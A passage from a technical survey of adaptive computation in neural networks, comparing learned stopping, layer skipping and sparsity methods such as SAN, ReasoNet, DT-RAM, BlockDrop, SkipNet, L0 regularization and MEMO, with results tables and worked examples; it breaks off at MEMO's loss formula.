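where the sum runs over the n steps that remain after dropout. This is ReasoNet's objective with equal stopping probabilities in place of the learned ones. The networks differ more when they answer, since ReasoNet uses the prediction from one step and SAN uses the average.

Liu and colleagues made the change partly because, they write, networks such as ReasoNet need reinforcement learning methods, "which are tricky to implement due to the instability issue", while they could train SAN with ordinary backpropagation. They also wanted to avoid what they call a step bias problem, in which a network relies too heavily on the prediction from one particular step.

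The remark about instability is hard to assess because Liu and colleagues trained SAN from ten random starts but reported only one score for ReasoNet, which doesn't show how much ReasoNet's results vary. ReasoNet's published rule has none of the sampling noise that makes policy gradients unstable, so the instability may have had another cause, such as a gate that settles too early on one depth. SAN trained moderately faster than ReasoNet. One pass through the data took 30 minutes with ReasoNet's gate, 24 with SAN and 22 with a plain five-step network.

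The concern about step bias has a clearer basis, since ReasoNet's rule hardly trains the answers at steps where the gate is unlikely to stop. Weighting the steps equally prevents this, although a step with a poor prediction still gets little training signal. Suppose four steps give the right word a probability of 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.1. The fifth step's share of the training signal is then 0.1/3.7, or 2.7%. Dropout raises this to about 4.5% on average, because it sometimes leaves the weak step with few others or none. The increase is modest, so much of dropout's benefit may come from its usual effect of reducing overfitting. SAN kept improving after 10 to 15 passes through the data, when the other versions began to level off, which is consistent with this explanation.

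### The comparison on equal terms

SAN's exact-match score on the SQuAD development questions was 5.4 points higher than ReasoNet++'s. Most of this difference was unrelated to stopping, because SAN also had a stronger encoder, with features such as word vectors from a translation network and a layer that relates each word of the passage to the others. For the same reason, Shen and colleagues had declined to draw conclusions about repeated reading from the scores of different networks.

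Liu and colleagues therefore put ReasoNet's gate and several alternatives on top of SAN's encoder:

| Method of answering | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 75.14 | 83.37 |
| Five steps, last prediction | 75.03 | 83.33 |
| Five steps, average prediction | 75.26 | 83.22 |
| Learned stopping (ReasoNet), at most five | 75.36 | 83.36 |
| Five steps, average prediction with dropout (SAN) | 76.24 | 84.06 |

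The gap between ReasoNet's gate and SAN shrinks from 5.4 points to 0.9 when both use the same encoder. The smaller gap is probably real, because SAN's ten runs from different random starts averaged 76.13 and ranged from 75.92 to 76.35, so even the worst run beat ReasoNet's single score.

Learned stopping no longer had a clear advantage over a fixed number of steps. ReasoNet beat the plain five-step network by 0.3 points of exact match and 0.03 of F1, and its F1 was no better than the one-step network's. Differences this small are within the noise. Liu and colleagues also trained SAN with only one step, which leaves no steps to average or drop. By their description, this is the same network as the one-step version in the table, but it scored 75.38 on exact match, 0.24 points above its apparent duplicate and slightly above ReasoNet.

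More surprisingly, the benefit of taking five steps also disappeared. Five steps had added 2.3 points in ReasoNet++, but here the plain five-step network did slightly worse than the one-step network. The extra steps may have been unnecessary because the stronger encoder already related distant parts of the passage before the first step. If so, repeated reading helped on SQuAD only when the encoder was weaker, and a gate could add little by choosing among depths that performed about equally well.

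SAN's lead depends on dropout, since averaging without it scored slightly below ReasoNet. Liu and colleagues did not try a similar form of dropout with the gate, such as randomly excluding some stopping steps during training, so the lead does not establish that fixed depth is better than learned depth. The results do show that they could outperform their own gate with a network that does not learn when to stop.

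### How much the number of steps matters

SAN's designers still had to choose the number of steps, so they trained separate networks with one to ten. They also took the network trained with five steps and tested it with other numbers. These are some of the exact-match scores:

| Steps | Trained and tested with this number | Trained with five, tested with this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.38 | 75.58 |
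| 2 | 75.43 | 75.85 |
| 3 | 75.89 | 75.98 |
| 5 | 76.24 | 76.24 |
| 6 | 75.99 | 76.11 |
| 10 | 76.04 | 75.89 |

Accuracy rose up to five steps and then levelled off. Liu and colleagues consider the difference in accuracy between five and ten steps no larger than the variation between random starts, and conclude that a rough search for the number of steps is enough.

The right-hand column is more relevant to saving computation. Stopping the five-step network after one step lowered its score by about 0.7 points, but it still scored 0.2 points higher than the network with ReasoNet's gate. It also beat both networks that had trained with one step, with about the same computation per answer. Training the network to answer at several depths apparently improved its answer at step 1, possibly because all the steps share an encoder. Kuo and colleagues later found a related effect in looped transformers.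 Varying the number of loops at random during training made predictions less sensitive to the number used afterwards.

A designer who wants faster answers can therefore train SAN once and choose a smaller number of steps later, without a gate, but every question then gets the same number of steps. A good gate might do better by using extra steps only on the questions that need them, but none of these experiments compares a gate with SAN at the same average number of steps.

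*Stochastic Answer Networks for Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Duh and Gao, 2018) also applied SAN to judging how two sentences are related, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Five-step SAN beat a one-step network with the same encoder on all five development sets, by 0.4 to 1.2 points on four and by 3.9 on SciTail, a set of science questions turned into sentence pairs. On SciTail, accuracy was 86.7% with two steps, peaked at 89.4% with five or six, and then fell. The one-step network had neither averaging nor dropout, so the gains cannot be attributed to the extra steps alone. The study also did not include a learned gate.

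The advantage was smaller when SAN's answering method was added to a large pre-trained network that could also adapt to the task. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, attached the method to BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on large amounts of plain text, and then trained the whole network on each task. SAN's method scored between 0.1 and 0.9 points higher than BERT's standard one-step output across four tasks. The largest gain was on a development set of only 276 sentence pairs, where 0.9 points amounts to two or three pairs.

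## Image recognition: fewer glances and skipped layers

Two years before ReasoNet, *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) presented RAM, a network that processes an image one small patch at a time. At each step, or glimpse, RAM examines a patch, updates an internal state and chooses where to look next. The computation depends on the number and size of the glimpses, not on the size of the image.

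RAM computes the centre of a normal distribution and draws a position from it. Backpropagation could pass through the draw, but not through the next step, cutting out a patch of pixels at that position, because that operation is not smooth. Mnih and colleagues therefore trained the choice of position with REINFORCE. The reward was 1 if the network named the right class after its last glimpse and 0 otherwise, and the baseline was a learned prediction of the reward. They trained the rest of the network with ordinary backpropagation.

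Each RAM network took a fixed number of glimpses. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, viewed in patches of 8 by 8, the error rate fell from 6.27% with two glimpses to 1.29% with six. Mnih and colleagues suggested adding an action that ends the sequence of glimpses. They mentioned preliminary experiments in which the network learned to stop once it could classify the image confidently, but gave no figures.

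### DT-RAM: adding a stop action

Three years later, Li, Yang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) added a stopping gate to RAM in *Dynamic Computational Time for Visual Attention* and named the result DT-RAM. After each glimpse, the network independently samples where to look next and whether to continue. REINFORCE trains both policies together with a single reward, so a lucky choice of position also gives undeserved credit to the stopping decisions in the same run.

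DT-RAM penalizes computation by discounting the reward for a right answer. A right answer after T steps earns a reward of γᵀ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing. With γ = 0.98, a right answer is worth 0.98 after one step and 0.89 after six. Unlike a fixed penalty per step, the discount can never make a quick wrong answer more rewarding than a slow right one. On the handwritten digits, raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 increased the average number of steps from 3.6 to 5.2 and reduced the error rate from 1.46% to 1.12%.

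Li and colleagues found DT-RAM hard to train from scratch, so they trained it in stages. They started with a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adapted it to their task. They then trained a fixed-step RAM on top of it, gradually increasing the number of steps. Finally, they added the gate and trained the whole network further with REINFORCE. They also used intermediate supervision, meaning the training loss includes the network's classification at every step it takes, not just the last.

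They tested the gradual increase and the intermediate supervision on fixed-step networks, using CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species:

| Training of the fixed-step network | Accuracy, 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures | 79.9% | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Without the gradual increase in steps | 79.9% | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Without intermediate supervision | 79.9% | 76.1% | 74.7% |

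Extra glimpses made the network worse without intermediate supervision, but the six-step network gained seven points with it, even though it had no gate and always answered at the last step. This experiment is close to the test that was missing for ReasoNet on large graphs. The result makes it more plausible that much of ReasoNet's 19-point lead came from training on its answers at every step.

### What learned stopping saved

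For their main results, Li and colleagues used a larger classifier and sharper images, with at most three steps. They tested it on the birds and on Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car:

| Version | Mean steps | Accuracy, birds | Accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| Always three steps (RAM) | 3 | 86.0% | 93.1% |
| Learned stopping (DT-RAM) | 1.9 | 86.0% | 93.1% |

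DT-RAM matched the accuracy of a network fixed at three steps while averaging 1.9 steps, or 37% fewer. The time saving would be smaller, because the first step processes a crop with four times as many pixels as the crop in each later step. On the team's graphics processor (GPU), the classifier alone took 42 milliseconds per image and the three-step network took 77, so each later step added about 17.5. At that rate, 1.9 steps would take about 58 milliseconds, or 25% less time than three.

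A second experiment on the bird images, with a smaller classifier and up to six steps, compared learned stopping with a simple rule. The rule stops the six-step RAM as soon as the probability of its most likely class passes a threshold.

| Stopping rule | Mean steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always three steps | 3 | 81.1% |
| Always four steps | 4 | 81.5% |
| Always five steps | 5 | 81.8% |
| Stop when confidence passes 0.6 | 1.9 | 81.2% |
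| Stop when confidence passes 0.9 | 3.6 | 81.3% |
| Learned stopping | 3.6 | 81.8% |

At an average of 3.6 steps, the learned policy was half a percentage point more accurate than the confidence rule, a difference of 29 of the 5,794 test images. Each method has only one score, so the difference could be luck. The confidence rule, which needs no training for stopping, was as accurate at an average of 1.9 steps as the fixed network was at three. DT-RAM mostly stopped after one or two steps or after five or six.

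In *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a successor to RAM called AdaptiveNN. It still uses a policy gradient to learn where to look, but it has no stop action. They trained it with run lengths drawn from a fixed distribution. A separate component learns to predict how much the result would improve with further glimpses. During training, this prediction is the baseline for the policy gradient. Afterwards, the network stops when the prediction falls to a threshold, which users can change to save more or less computation without retraining.

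On ImageNet, AdaptiveNN matched two standard classifiers with 5.4 and 3.6 times fewer arithmetic operations. These figures combine the effects of examining only small patches and stopping early, so they don't show how much the stopping rule contributed.

### BlockDrop: choosing all the layers at once

Other researchers applied the same idea to the layers of an ordinary image classifier. A residual network, or ResNet, is built from blocks of layers, and each block computes a correction and adds it to its input. If the network skips a block, that block's input passes on unchanged and later blocks can still use it. Skipping is more flexible than stopping, because a network can skip the tenth block and still run the eleventh.

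The freedom to skip any block makes training harder. ReasoNet could add up the results of every possible stopping step, but a ResNet with 33 blocks has 2³³ possible combinations of blocks to run, more than eight billion. Researchers therefore have to sample combinations or use an approximation.

Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2017), in *BlockDrop*, used a small separate network that looks at the image first and outputs a probability of keeping each block. A random draw for each block then settles which ones the ResNet runs. If it runs n of its K blocks, the reward is

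1 − (n/K)² for a right answer, and −c for a wrong one.

The designer chooses the penalty c for a wrong answer. Suppose a 33-block network would certainly classify an image correctly with 25 blocks. Dropping one more block raises the reward for a right answer from 0.43 to 0.47. With c = 5, this increases the expected reward only if it adds less than about 0.8 percentage points to the risk of an error.

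The baseline is the reward for the most probable combination of blocks, which keeps every block whose probability is above one half. It comes from a second run on the same image, so it reflects the image's difficulty. Wu and colleagues also kept the sampling probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 during training, so that the policy continued to sample other combinations.

Training from a random policy failed, which the researchers attributed to the number of possible combinations of blocks. They instead started with a fully trained ResNet and used a curriculum. At first the policy controlled only the last block, and all the others stayed on. It then gained control of one more block in each pass through the data, working back towards the input. Finally, they trained the ResNet and the policy together.

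The last stage, joint training, was essential. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a 54-block ResNet was 93.2% accurate. BlockDrop ran 20 blocks on average with 75.4% accuracy after the curriculum alone, and 17 blocks with 93.6% accuracy after joint training. But a network that always ran the same 17 evenly spaced blocks, with the same further training, reached 92.7%. Most of the saving on this dataset therefore came from adapting the ResNet to fewer blocks, and choosing the blocks for each image added about one percentage point of accuracy. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, choosing them for each image added nearly four points.

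On ImageNet, BlockDrop matched the full network's accuracy of 76.4% with 20% fewer operations. It ran 24.8 of the 33 blocks on average, and a fixed ResNet with 25 blocks scored 75.9% with slightly fewer operations than BlockDrop. The number of blocks BlockDrop ran hardly varied between images, with a standard deviation of one, so any advantage from adapting to the image must have come mostly from which blocks it ran rather than how many.

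### SkipNet: deciding layer by layer

*SkipNet* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) instead places a gate before each block. The gate takes the output of the previous layers and either runs the next block or skips it. In the best version, all the gates share one small recurrent network, which adds only 0.04% to the computation of a block.

Training minimizes the usual classification loss minus a reward for skipping, α × (blocks skipped)/(total blocks), where α is the weight given to saved computation. Backpropagation trains the layers that ran, and REINFORCE trains the gates. The reward for each gate counts only skips at or after that gate, since a gate can't affect earlier ones.

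SkipNet also needed a warm start before training with REINFORCE. In this first stage, the network rounds each gate's output to 0 or 1 when it computes an answer, but backpropagation treats the output as continuous, similar to the straight-through estimator. REINFORCE then refines the gates and layers together. On CIFAR-10, a 38-layer SkipNet trained by REINFORCE alone was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes. Adding the classification loss helped, but without the first stage the network was still less accurate than an ordinary ResNet of the same depth.

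The first stage reduced computation without penalizing it, and Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because shallower networks are easier to train. REINFORCE cut computation by a further 10% or more. In SkipNet, a smooth approximation therefore achieved much of the reduction, and reinforcement learning refined the result. *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (2017) presented a similar network that uses only a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the gate's scores and replaces the yes-or-no choice with a smooth version when calculating gradients.

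With both stages, the deepest SkipNets stayed within half a point of the full networks' accuracy and used 50% fewer operations on CIFAR-10, 37% fewer on CIFAR-100, 30% fewer on ImageNet and 86% fewer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The SVHN figure is less impressive than it looks, because an ordinary 38-layer ResNet scores 97.94% there, close to the full 152-layer network's 98.14%, with about three-quarters less computation. On ImageNet, replacing the 101-layer ResNet with a 50-layer one lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, so SkipNet's smaller saving there is better evidence for skipping.

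### Operation counts and measured time

All of these savings for SkipNet, and BlockDrop's 20% on ImageNet, are counts of arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues also measured running time on CIFAR-10. They built a second version of BlockDrop that decides block by block, and compared versions with equal accuracy and equal numbers of blocks:

| Version of the 54-block network | Time per image |
|---|---|
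| All blocks | 24.1 ms |
| BlockDrop, all choices made at once | 10.9 ms |
| BlockDrop, choices made block by block | 29.1 ms |

Deciding before each block whether to skip it took longer than running the whole network. The gates that make these decisions in principle have better information, because they can use what the earlier layers have computed, but the network has to pause for each decision. Each gate does very little arithmetic, so the delay probably comes from the pauses and from moving data, neither of which an operation count includes.

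Later work found that the gap between savings in operations and savings in time depends on what the network skips. In *Latency-aware Unified Dynamic Networks for Efficient Image Recognition*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a model that predicts running time on a given processor, checked it against a real GPU, and used it to design networks that skip computation efficiently. In one comparison, they used a 101-layer ResNet in an object detector. Skipping whole blocks cut operations by 39% and time by 42% on one GPU, with no loss of accuracy. Skipping small patches of the image within each block cut operations by 36% but time by only 4%, and on another GPU the network ran 23% slower than the full version. Skipping a whole block leaves the remaining operations unchanged, so existing software still runs them efficiently.

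This supports SkipNet's basic design, though not necessarily its training method. Han and colleagues trained their gates with the Gumbel-softmax instead of reinforcement learning, and their networks were considerably more accurate than SkipNet for the same number of operations. The comparison does not isolate the training method, because their networks also learned to imitate the outputs of the full ResNet. For image classification, their block-skipping version reduced the 101-layer ResNet's running time by about 53%. In three of the network's four stages, most blocks ran on either nearly every image or almost none, and the choice depended on the image mainly in the third stage. Permanently removing the rarely used blocks would therefore have achieved much of the saving.

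## Learned sparsity: paying for each active unit

BlockDrop and SkipNet switch whole blocks of layers on and off, but gates can also control much smaller parts of a network. A layer contains many units, or artificial neurons, that each compute one number from the outputs of the previous layer. Conditional computation uses gates to choose which units to run for each input, while pruning uses training to identify unnecessary units and removes them for every input. Both produce a sparse network, in which only some of the units are active.

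Learning which units to run resembles learning how many steps to run. Both involve yes-or-no gates, which ordinary backpropagation can't train, and both need a penalty on use, because an extra unit or step usually improves the fit to the training data at least slightly. The expected number of active units or steps is also calculated the same way, by adding up the probabilities that each unit is on or that each step is reached. In the three-step example from the first section, the probabilities of reaching each step are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to the same 2.2 steps.

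ReasoNet's training adds up the outcomes of every possible stopping step, but here, as with BlockDrop, there are far too many combinations of gates to do that.

### Choosing units with a policy gradient

In *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for Faster Models*, Emmanuel Bengio, Bacon and colleagues (2015) trained such gates with REINFORCE. They divided each hidden layer into equal groups of neighbouring units. A small gating component for each layer computes a probability σⱼ for each group j from the previous layer's outputs. The network then independently draws a 1 (with probability σⱼ) or a 0 for each group and multiplies the group's outputs by it. These ones and zeros form a Bernoulli mask, and the network can skip any group whose entry is 0.

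Backpropagation trains the units' weights. For the gates, the policy gradient uses only the prediction loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right class. It includes no charge for active units, and the published formula has no baseline. The pressure to save computation comes from three extra terms, or regularizers, which depend on the probabilities and not on the random draws, so backpropagation can handle them exactly. With a target share τ of active groups, they are:

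- average use: L_b = Σⱼ |(mean of σⱼ over inputs) − τ|
- use per example: L_e = mean over inputs of |(mean of σⱼ over groups) − τ|
- variety: L_v = −Σⱼ (variance of σⱼ over inputs)

Suppose a layer has four groups and a target of one quarter, and there are four equally common kinds of input. Four possible policies score as follows, where lower is better:

| Policy | L_b | L_e | L_v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
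| Every group has probability 0.25 on every input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One group is always on, the others never | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| All groups are on for one kind of input, none for the rest | 0 | 0.375 | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| A different group is on for each kind of input | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The average-use term prevents the network from relying on one group, and the per-example term prevents it from using all its computation on a few inputs. Without the variety term, choosing groups at random would score as well as a policy in which each group specializes. The first two terms also penalize using too few groups, which an ordinary compute penalty does not do.

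### What the gates saved

On CIFAR-10, the gated network matched a larger-running dense network, meaning one that always uses all its units, in about a quarter of the time. All these networks have two hidden layers, and the times are for the whole test set on a single processor core:

| Network | Test error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned gates, 640 units per layer | 49.7% | 2.0 s |
| Random groups, 640 units per layer, 17% on | 62.9% | 1.93 s |
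| Dense, 480 units per layer | 49.7% | 8.34 s |
| Dense, 128 units per layer | 54.6% | 2.31 s |

The last row is the closest equivalent to a fixed-depth control, because a network that always ran the same groups would be a smaller dense network. The gated network ran about 115 units per layer on average. Choosing them for each input therefore lowered the error by about five percentage points with a similar amount of computation. The random groups did much worse, so the benefit did not come from switching units off at random, as dropout does.

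The saving depended on special code that skips the zeros in the mask. With standard code, the gated network took 10.4 seconds, longer than the dense one. The 5.3-times speedup that Bengio and colleagues list for this network compares the gated network with and without the special code. The error rates are also very high for image recognition. Fully connected layers suit images poorly, and the ResNets in the previous section misclassified only about 7% of the CIFAR-10 images.

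On SVHN, the best gated network, with 800 and 704 units in its two layers, had an error of 7.3% and took 10.2 seconds. A dense network of similar size, with 800 and 736 units, had an error of 10.0% and took 10.7 seconds, so the gated network was more accurate but barely faster. The best dense network had an error of 9.1% and took 16.8 seconds. The gates may have reduced overfitting, or the search over settings may have favoured the gated network, whose results varied widely between randomly chosen settings.

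On the handwritten digits of MNIST, gating gave no useful speedup because the network was too small to benefit much from the special code. The gated network, with 256 units in 16 groups, had an error of 2.3%. A dense network with 256 units had an error of 1.9%, and one with 32 units, which does about as much arithmetic as the gated network, had an error of 2.8%.

### What went wrong in training

Without the regularizers, training tended to fail, with the gates either switching on more and more units, with probabilities close to 1, or discarding some units very early. An early rejection is probably hard to reverse because a group that rarely runs has little chance to improve. The variety term only slightly affected final accuracy but made training considerably faster.

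The target also did not cap the share of groups that ran. The best CIFAR-10 network had a target of 1/16, or 6.25%, but ran 18% of its groups. Bengio and colleagues attribute this mainly to REINFORCE, which pushed the probabilities up. This would be expected when the policy gradient rewards only accuracy and the regularizers have to push the probabilities down. The researchers compensated by setting the target lower than the share they wanted, since 1/16 is less than one group in a layer of ten. Training also took 1.5 to 3 times longer than for dense networks. They suggested trying a more efficient policy-gradient method and penalizing computation time directly.

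Researchers have recently returned to policy gradients for this kind of choice in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts. Such a model usually runs the K experts with the highest scores for each word or image patch. The designer sets K in advance, so training doesn't have to penalize the use of experts and only has to improve the choice among them. *MoE-GRPO* (2026) describes a method that samples different combinations of experts and reinforces those that earn higher rewards. To keep training stable, the method also discourages the model from choosing experts it rarely uses for a given type of input, such as images.

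### L0 regularization: a gate with a slope

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, avoided the policy gradient altogether. The L0 norm of a list of numbers is the count of those that are not zero. Their method attaches a random gate to each weight, or to all the weights of a unit, and minimizes

expected prediction loss + λ Σⱼ πⱼ,

where πⱼ is the probability that gate j is not zero and λ is the price of an active gate. These probabilities do not depend on the input, so the finished network does the same computation every time. Among networks that repeat a step, the counterpart would be learning one fixed depth for all inputs.

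The price is a smooth function of the probabilities, but the prediction loss depends on the random draws. Louizos and colleagues rejected REINFORCE because of its high variance and the straight-through estimator because its gradients are biased. A third option was the concrete distribution, the two-way form of the Gumbel-softmax, but its values lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the network can never skip a unit completely. Their hard concrete distribution solves this by stretching the range and cutting off the ends. Each gate has one trainable number a, and training draws its value z as follows:

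1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = logistic((log u − log(1 − u) + a)/β), with β = 2/3.
3. Stretch the result to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

When a gate has a = 0 and u is 0.1, s is 0.036 and the stretched value is −0.057, so the gate is exactly 0. If u is 0.9, the gate is exactly 1. If u is 0.7, the gate is 0.84, and a small increase in a would raise it slightly. Backpropagation can use that slope to adjust a, as it can with a draw from a normal distribution. Researchers call this technique reparameterization.

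The probability that the gate is not zero also has a simple formula, logistic(a + 1.6), with these settings. For three gates it gives:

| a | Probability of being active | Slope of that probability in a | Gate value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.026 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.832 | 0.140 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.198 | 0.159 | 0 |

The expected number of active gates is the sum of the second column, 2.00. At 0.1 per gate, the penalty is 0.2, and backpropagation can lower it by adjusting each *a* according to the slopes in the third column. The slope is small for a gate that is almost always on, so the penalty has little effect on that gate at first.

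The last column shows each gate's fixed value after training, when Louizos and colleagues remove the noise and replace s with logistic(a). A gate is then zero only if a is below about −2.4, which corresponds to a 31% chance of being active during training. If every gate in a layer had a 40% chance of being active, the layer would run 40% of its units on average during training and all of them afterwards.

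On MNIST, the method reduced a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 219 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100 units, with an error of 1.4%. With a separate penalty for each layer, it reduced the network to 266 inputs and hidden layers of 88 and 33 units, with an error of 1.8%, similar to other pruning methods of the time. On CIFAR-10, a large residual network using the method had a median error of 3.83%, compared with 3.89% for the same network with ordinary dropout.

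*MEMO* cites this work and ReasoNet as earlier uses of REINFORCE to vary the amount of computation. Citing this work is a mistake, because Louizos and colleagues mention REINFORCE only to reject it, and their finished network does not vary its computation. ReasoNet is a doubtful example too, because its training samples no actions. *MEMO* is on firmer ground when it compares its penalty on memory reads with the penalty used here, since the two have a similar purpose, though their formulas differ.

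### Tests on larger networks

In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) ran over 4,000 experiments to compare L0 regularization with other pruning methods on two larger networks. The simplest alternative was magnitude pruning, which gradually removes the weights closest to zero. On a transformer for translating English into German, L0 regularization was among the best methods when it removed a low to moderate share of the weights. Magnitude pruning was better when a high share was removed, and it trained 1.24 times faster.

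Gale and colleagues could not get L0 regularization to work on a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Across hundreds of experiments, the network either kept its accuracy but lost no weights, or lost weights and did little better than guessing. They also found that a residual network for CIFAR-10 could be sparse during training but have no zero weights afterwards, the mismatch described above. When they checked the original CIFAR-10 results, they found errors in the published operation counts.

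Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, traced much of the failure to two details of training. First, the gates' original learning rate was so low that they barely moved. At that rate, a CIFAR-10 network still had 99.8% of its parameters after pruning and did all of its original operations. Second, closing a gate also reduced weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so training closed far too many gates. After the researchers raised the gates' learning rate and stopped weight decay from influencing them, residual networks became sparse without losing much accuracy.

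### A limit instead of a price

The same researchers also replaced the price with a limit. Under a penalty, the designer chooses λ and finds out after training how many gates remain active. The right value is hard to guess: Bengio and colleagues gave their sparsity terms a weight of 200 on MNIST and 20 in their best CIFAR-10 network. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses the largest acceptable share of active gates, and training adjusts the price to meet it:

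new λ = max(0, λ + η × (current share − target share)),

where η is a small learning rate. If 90% of the gates are active and the target is 50%, the price rises at every update until enough gates close. This adjustable price is a Lagrange multiplier. By the time the network reaches the target, the price may be so high that it keeps closing gates, so Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset it to zero whenever the network is within the limit.

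They compared the two approaches on an 18-layer ResNet and a set of small images, with a separate penalty or limit for each layer. Raising the penalty weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduced the share of active gates only from 88% to 79%. A weight of 0.1 reduced it to 36%, and a weight of 1 closed every gate in a layer and ruined the network. Limits of 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% produced those same shares, and a limit of 20% produced 23%. On a much simpler network, finding a penalty weight that left 50% of the gates active took at least six complete training runs.

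The constraint made sparsity easier to control, but it did not make the network more accurate. On CIFAR-10, a penalized network with 48% of its gates active and a constrained one with 50% both had an average error of 4.02%. Both used the corrected learning rate and weight decay, so those corrections, not the constraint, explain why pruning now worked on residual networks.

Limiting the number of active gates also limits computation only approximately. In a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, allowing half the gates to be active across the network left 58% of the operations, while allowing half in each layer left 38%. The errors were 27.5% and 27.9% respectively, compared with 23.9% for the full network. A designer with a fixed time limit would have to constrain the operations, or preferably the measured time.

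Sometimes no penalty weight gives the desired result. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, prove this for a simple mathematical problem in which every weight leads either to breaking the limit or to saving far more than necessary. The same can happen with stopping. Suppose a network is right 60% of the time after one step, 70% after two and 90% after three. Two steps are better than one only if the penalty is below 10 points per step, and better than three only if it is above 20, so no penalty makes two steps the best choice. Above 15 points the best choice is one step, and below 15 it is three. If the network is instead limited to two steps on average, it can reach 75% accuracy by stopping after one step half the time and after three steps the other half.

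Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a network may meet a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data. They consider penalties more appropriate when staying within a limit is preferred but not required. For a stopping gate, a constraint makes sense if a product must answer within a certain time on average, and a penalty if the designer knows how much extra accuracy would justify another step.

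Researchers now combine hard concrete gates with a sparsity target to prune language models. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) describes one such method, which usually spends more than half of training gradually raising the share of gates to be closed. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the sparsity target but remove the randomness from the gates. They argue that sampled gates slow training and differ from the fixed gates that the finished model uses. Each of their gates is a trainable number, or 0 if that number is negative. A separate smooth score approximates the number of active gates, and the approximation becomes more accurate during training. The model's original weights stay fixed, so there is much less to train. On models with up to 32 billion parameters, performance fell by as little as 1%, and the method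 did better than earlier ones when removing 20% of the prunable components.

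## MEMO: learning how many memory reads to make

DeepMind's 2020 network MEMO answers questions by reading a store of separate facts, much as ReasoNet reads the words of an article. After each read, MEMO updates its query with what it retrieved, and a stopping gate determines whether it reads again or answers. MEMO is a better test of the policy gradient than ReasoNet because it samples its stopping decisions during training. It also has a compute penalty, which ReasoNet lacks.

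MEMO builds on the end-to-end memory network, a 2015 design that makes a fixed number of reads. It adds the gate and uses a more elaborate attention mechanism. It also keeps the vectors for the items in a fact separate and learns how to weight each one, whereas the older network adds them together.

### What the gate receives

ReasoNet's gate computes its output from the network's whole internal state. MEMO's gate is a small, separate recurrent network with only two inputs: the number of reads so far, and the distance between the latest attention pattern and the one before it. This is the Bhattacharyya distance,

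d = −log Σᵢ √(vᵢ wᵢ),

where vᵢ and wᵢ are the weights on fact i in two successive reads. Suppose the memory holds three facts and the weights move from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The distance is 0.41. If the next read has weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the distance drops to 0.01.

The idea comes from REMERGE, a model of human memory that uses what it retrieves as its next query until the retrieved content stops changing. If attention stays on the same fact, another read will only retrieve the same information. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* describes how researchers have since tried similar signals, such as the change in a looped transformer's predictions from one loop to the next.

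Waiting for attention to settle takes one redundant read to detect that nothing has changed. After the first read, there is no earlier attention pattern to compare with, so the gate has almost no information about how one question differs from another and can't reliably identify the questions that need only one read.

### Rewards and discounting

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and REINFORCE trains the gate. The gate network has a second output, a value function V, which learns to predict future reward. Training scores each decision with the sum

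R̂ₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ V(sₜ₊ₙ),

where sₜ is the gate's input at read t and γ is a discount of 0.85 or 0.9. The sum counts the actual rewards for n reads and uses the prediction for everything after that. The prediction is less noisy than the actual outcome, but it biases the estimate for as long as it is inaccurate.

*MEMO* does not specify whether the network collects the reward after every read or only after the last. If it collected the reward after every read, a network that already had the right answer could earn up to 0.9 more by reading again. The largest penalty weight the team tried, 0.1, would hardly offset this, and the network would tend to run to its maximum depth. The network did not do this, so a single reward at the end is more likely.

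In that case the discount also penalizes computation, as it does in the image network DT-RAM, but more strongly. With γ = 0.85, another read is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by a factor of at least 1/0.85, for instance from 50% to 59%. DT-RAM's discount was only 1% or 2% per step.

The policy gradient trains only the gate, while the memory and the attention mechanism learn by backpropagation from the error in the answer. The noise of the policy gradient therefore does not directly affect most of the network. But this separation weakens the paper's claim that the compute penalty pushes the network toward representations that need less computation, because the penalty can influence the representations only indirectly, by changing how many reads the network makes before it answers.

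### A penalty with a doubtful sign

The training loss includes a term that the designers added to reduce the expected number of reads:

L_Hop = −E[π],

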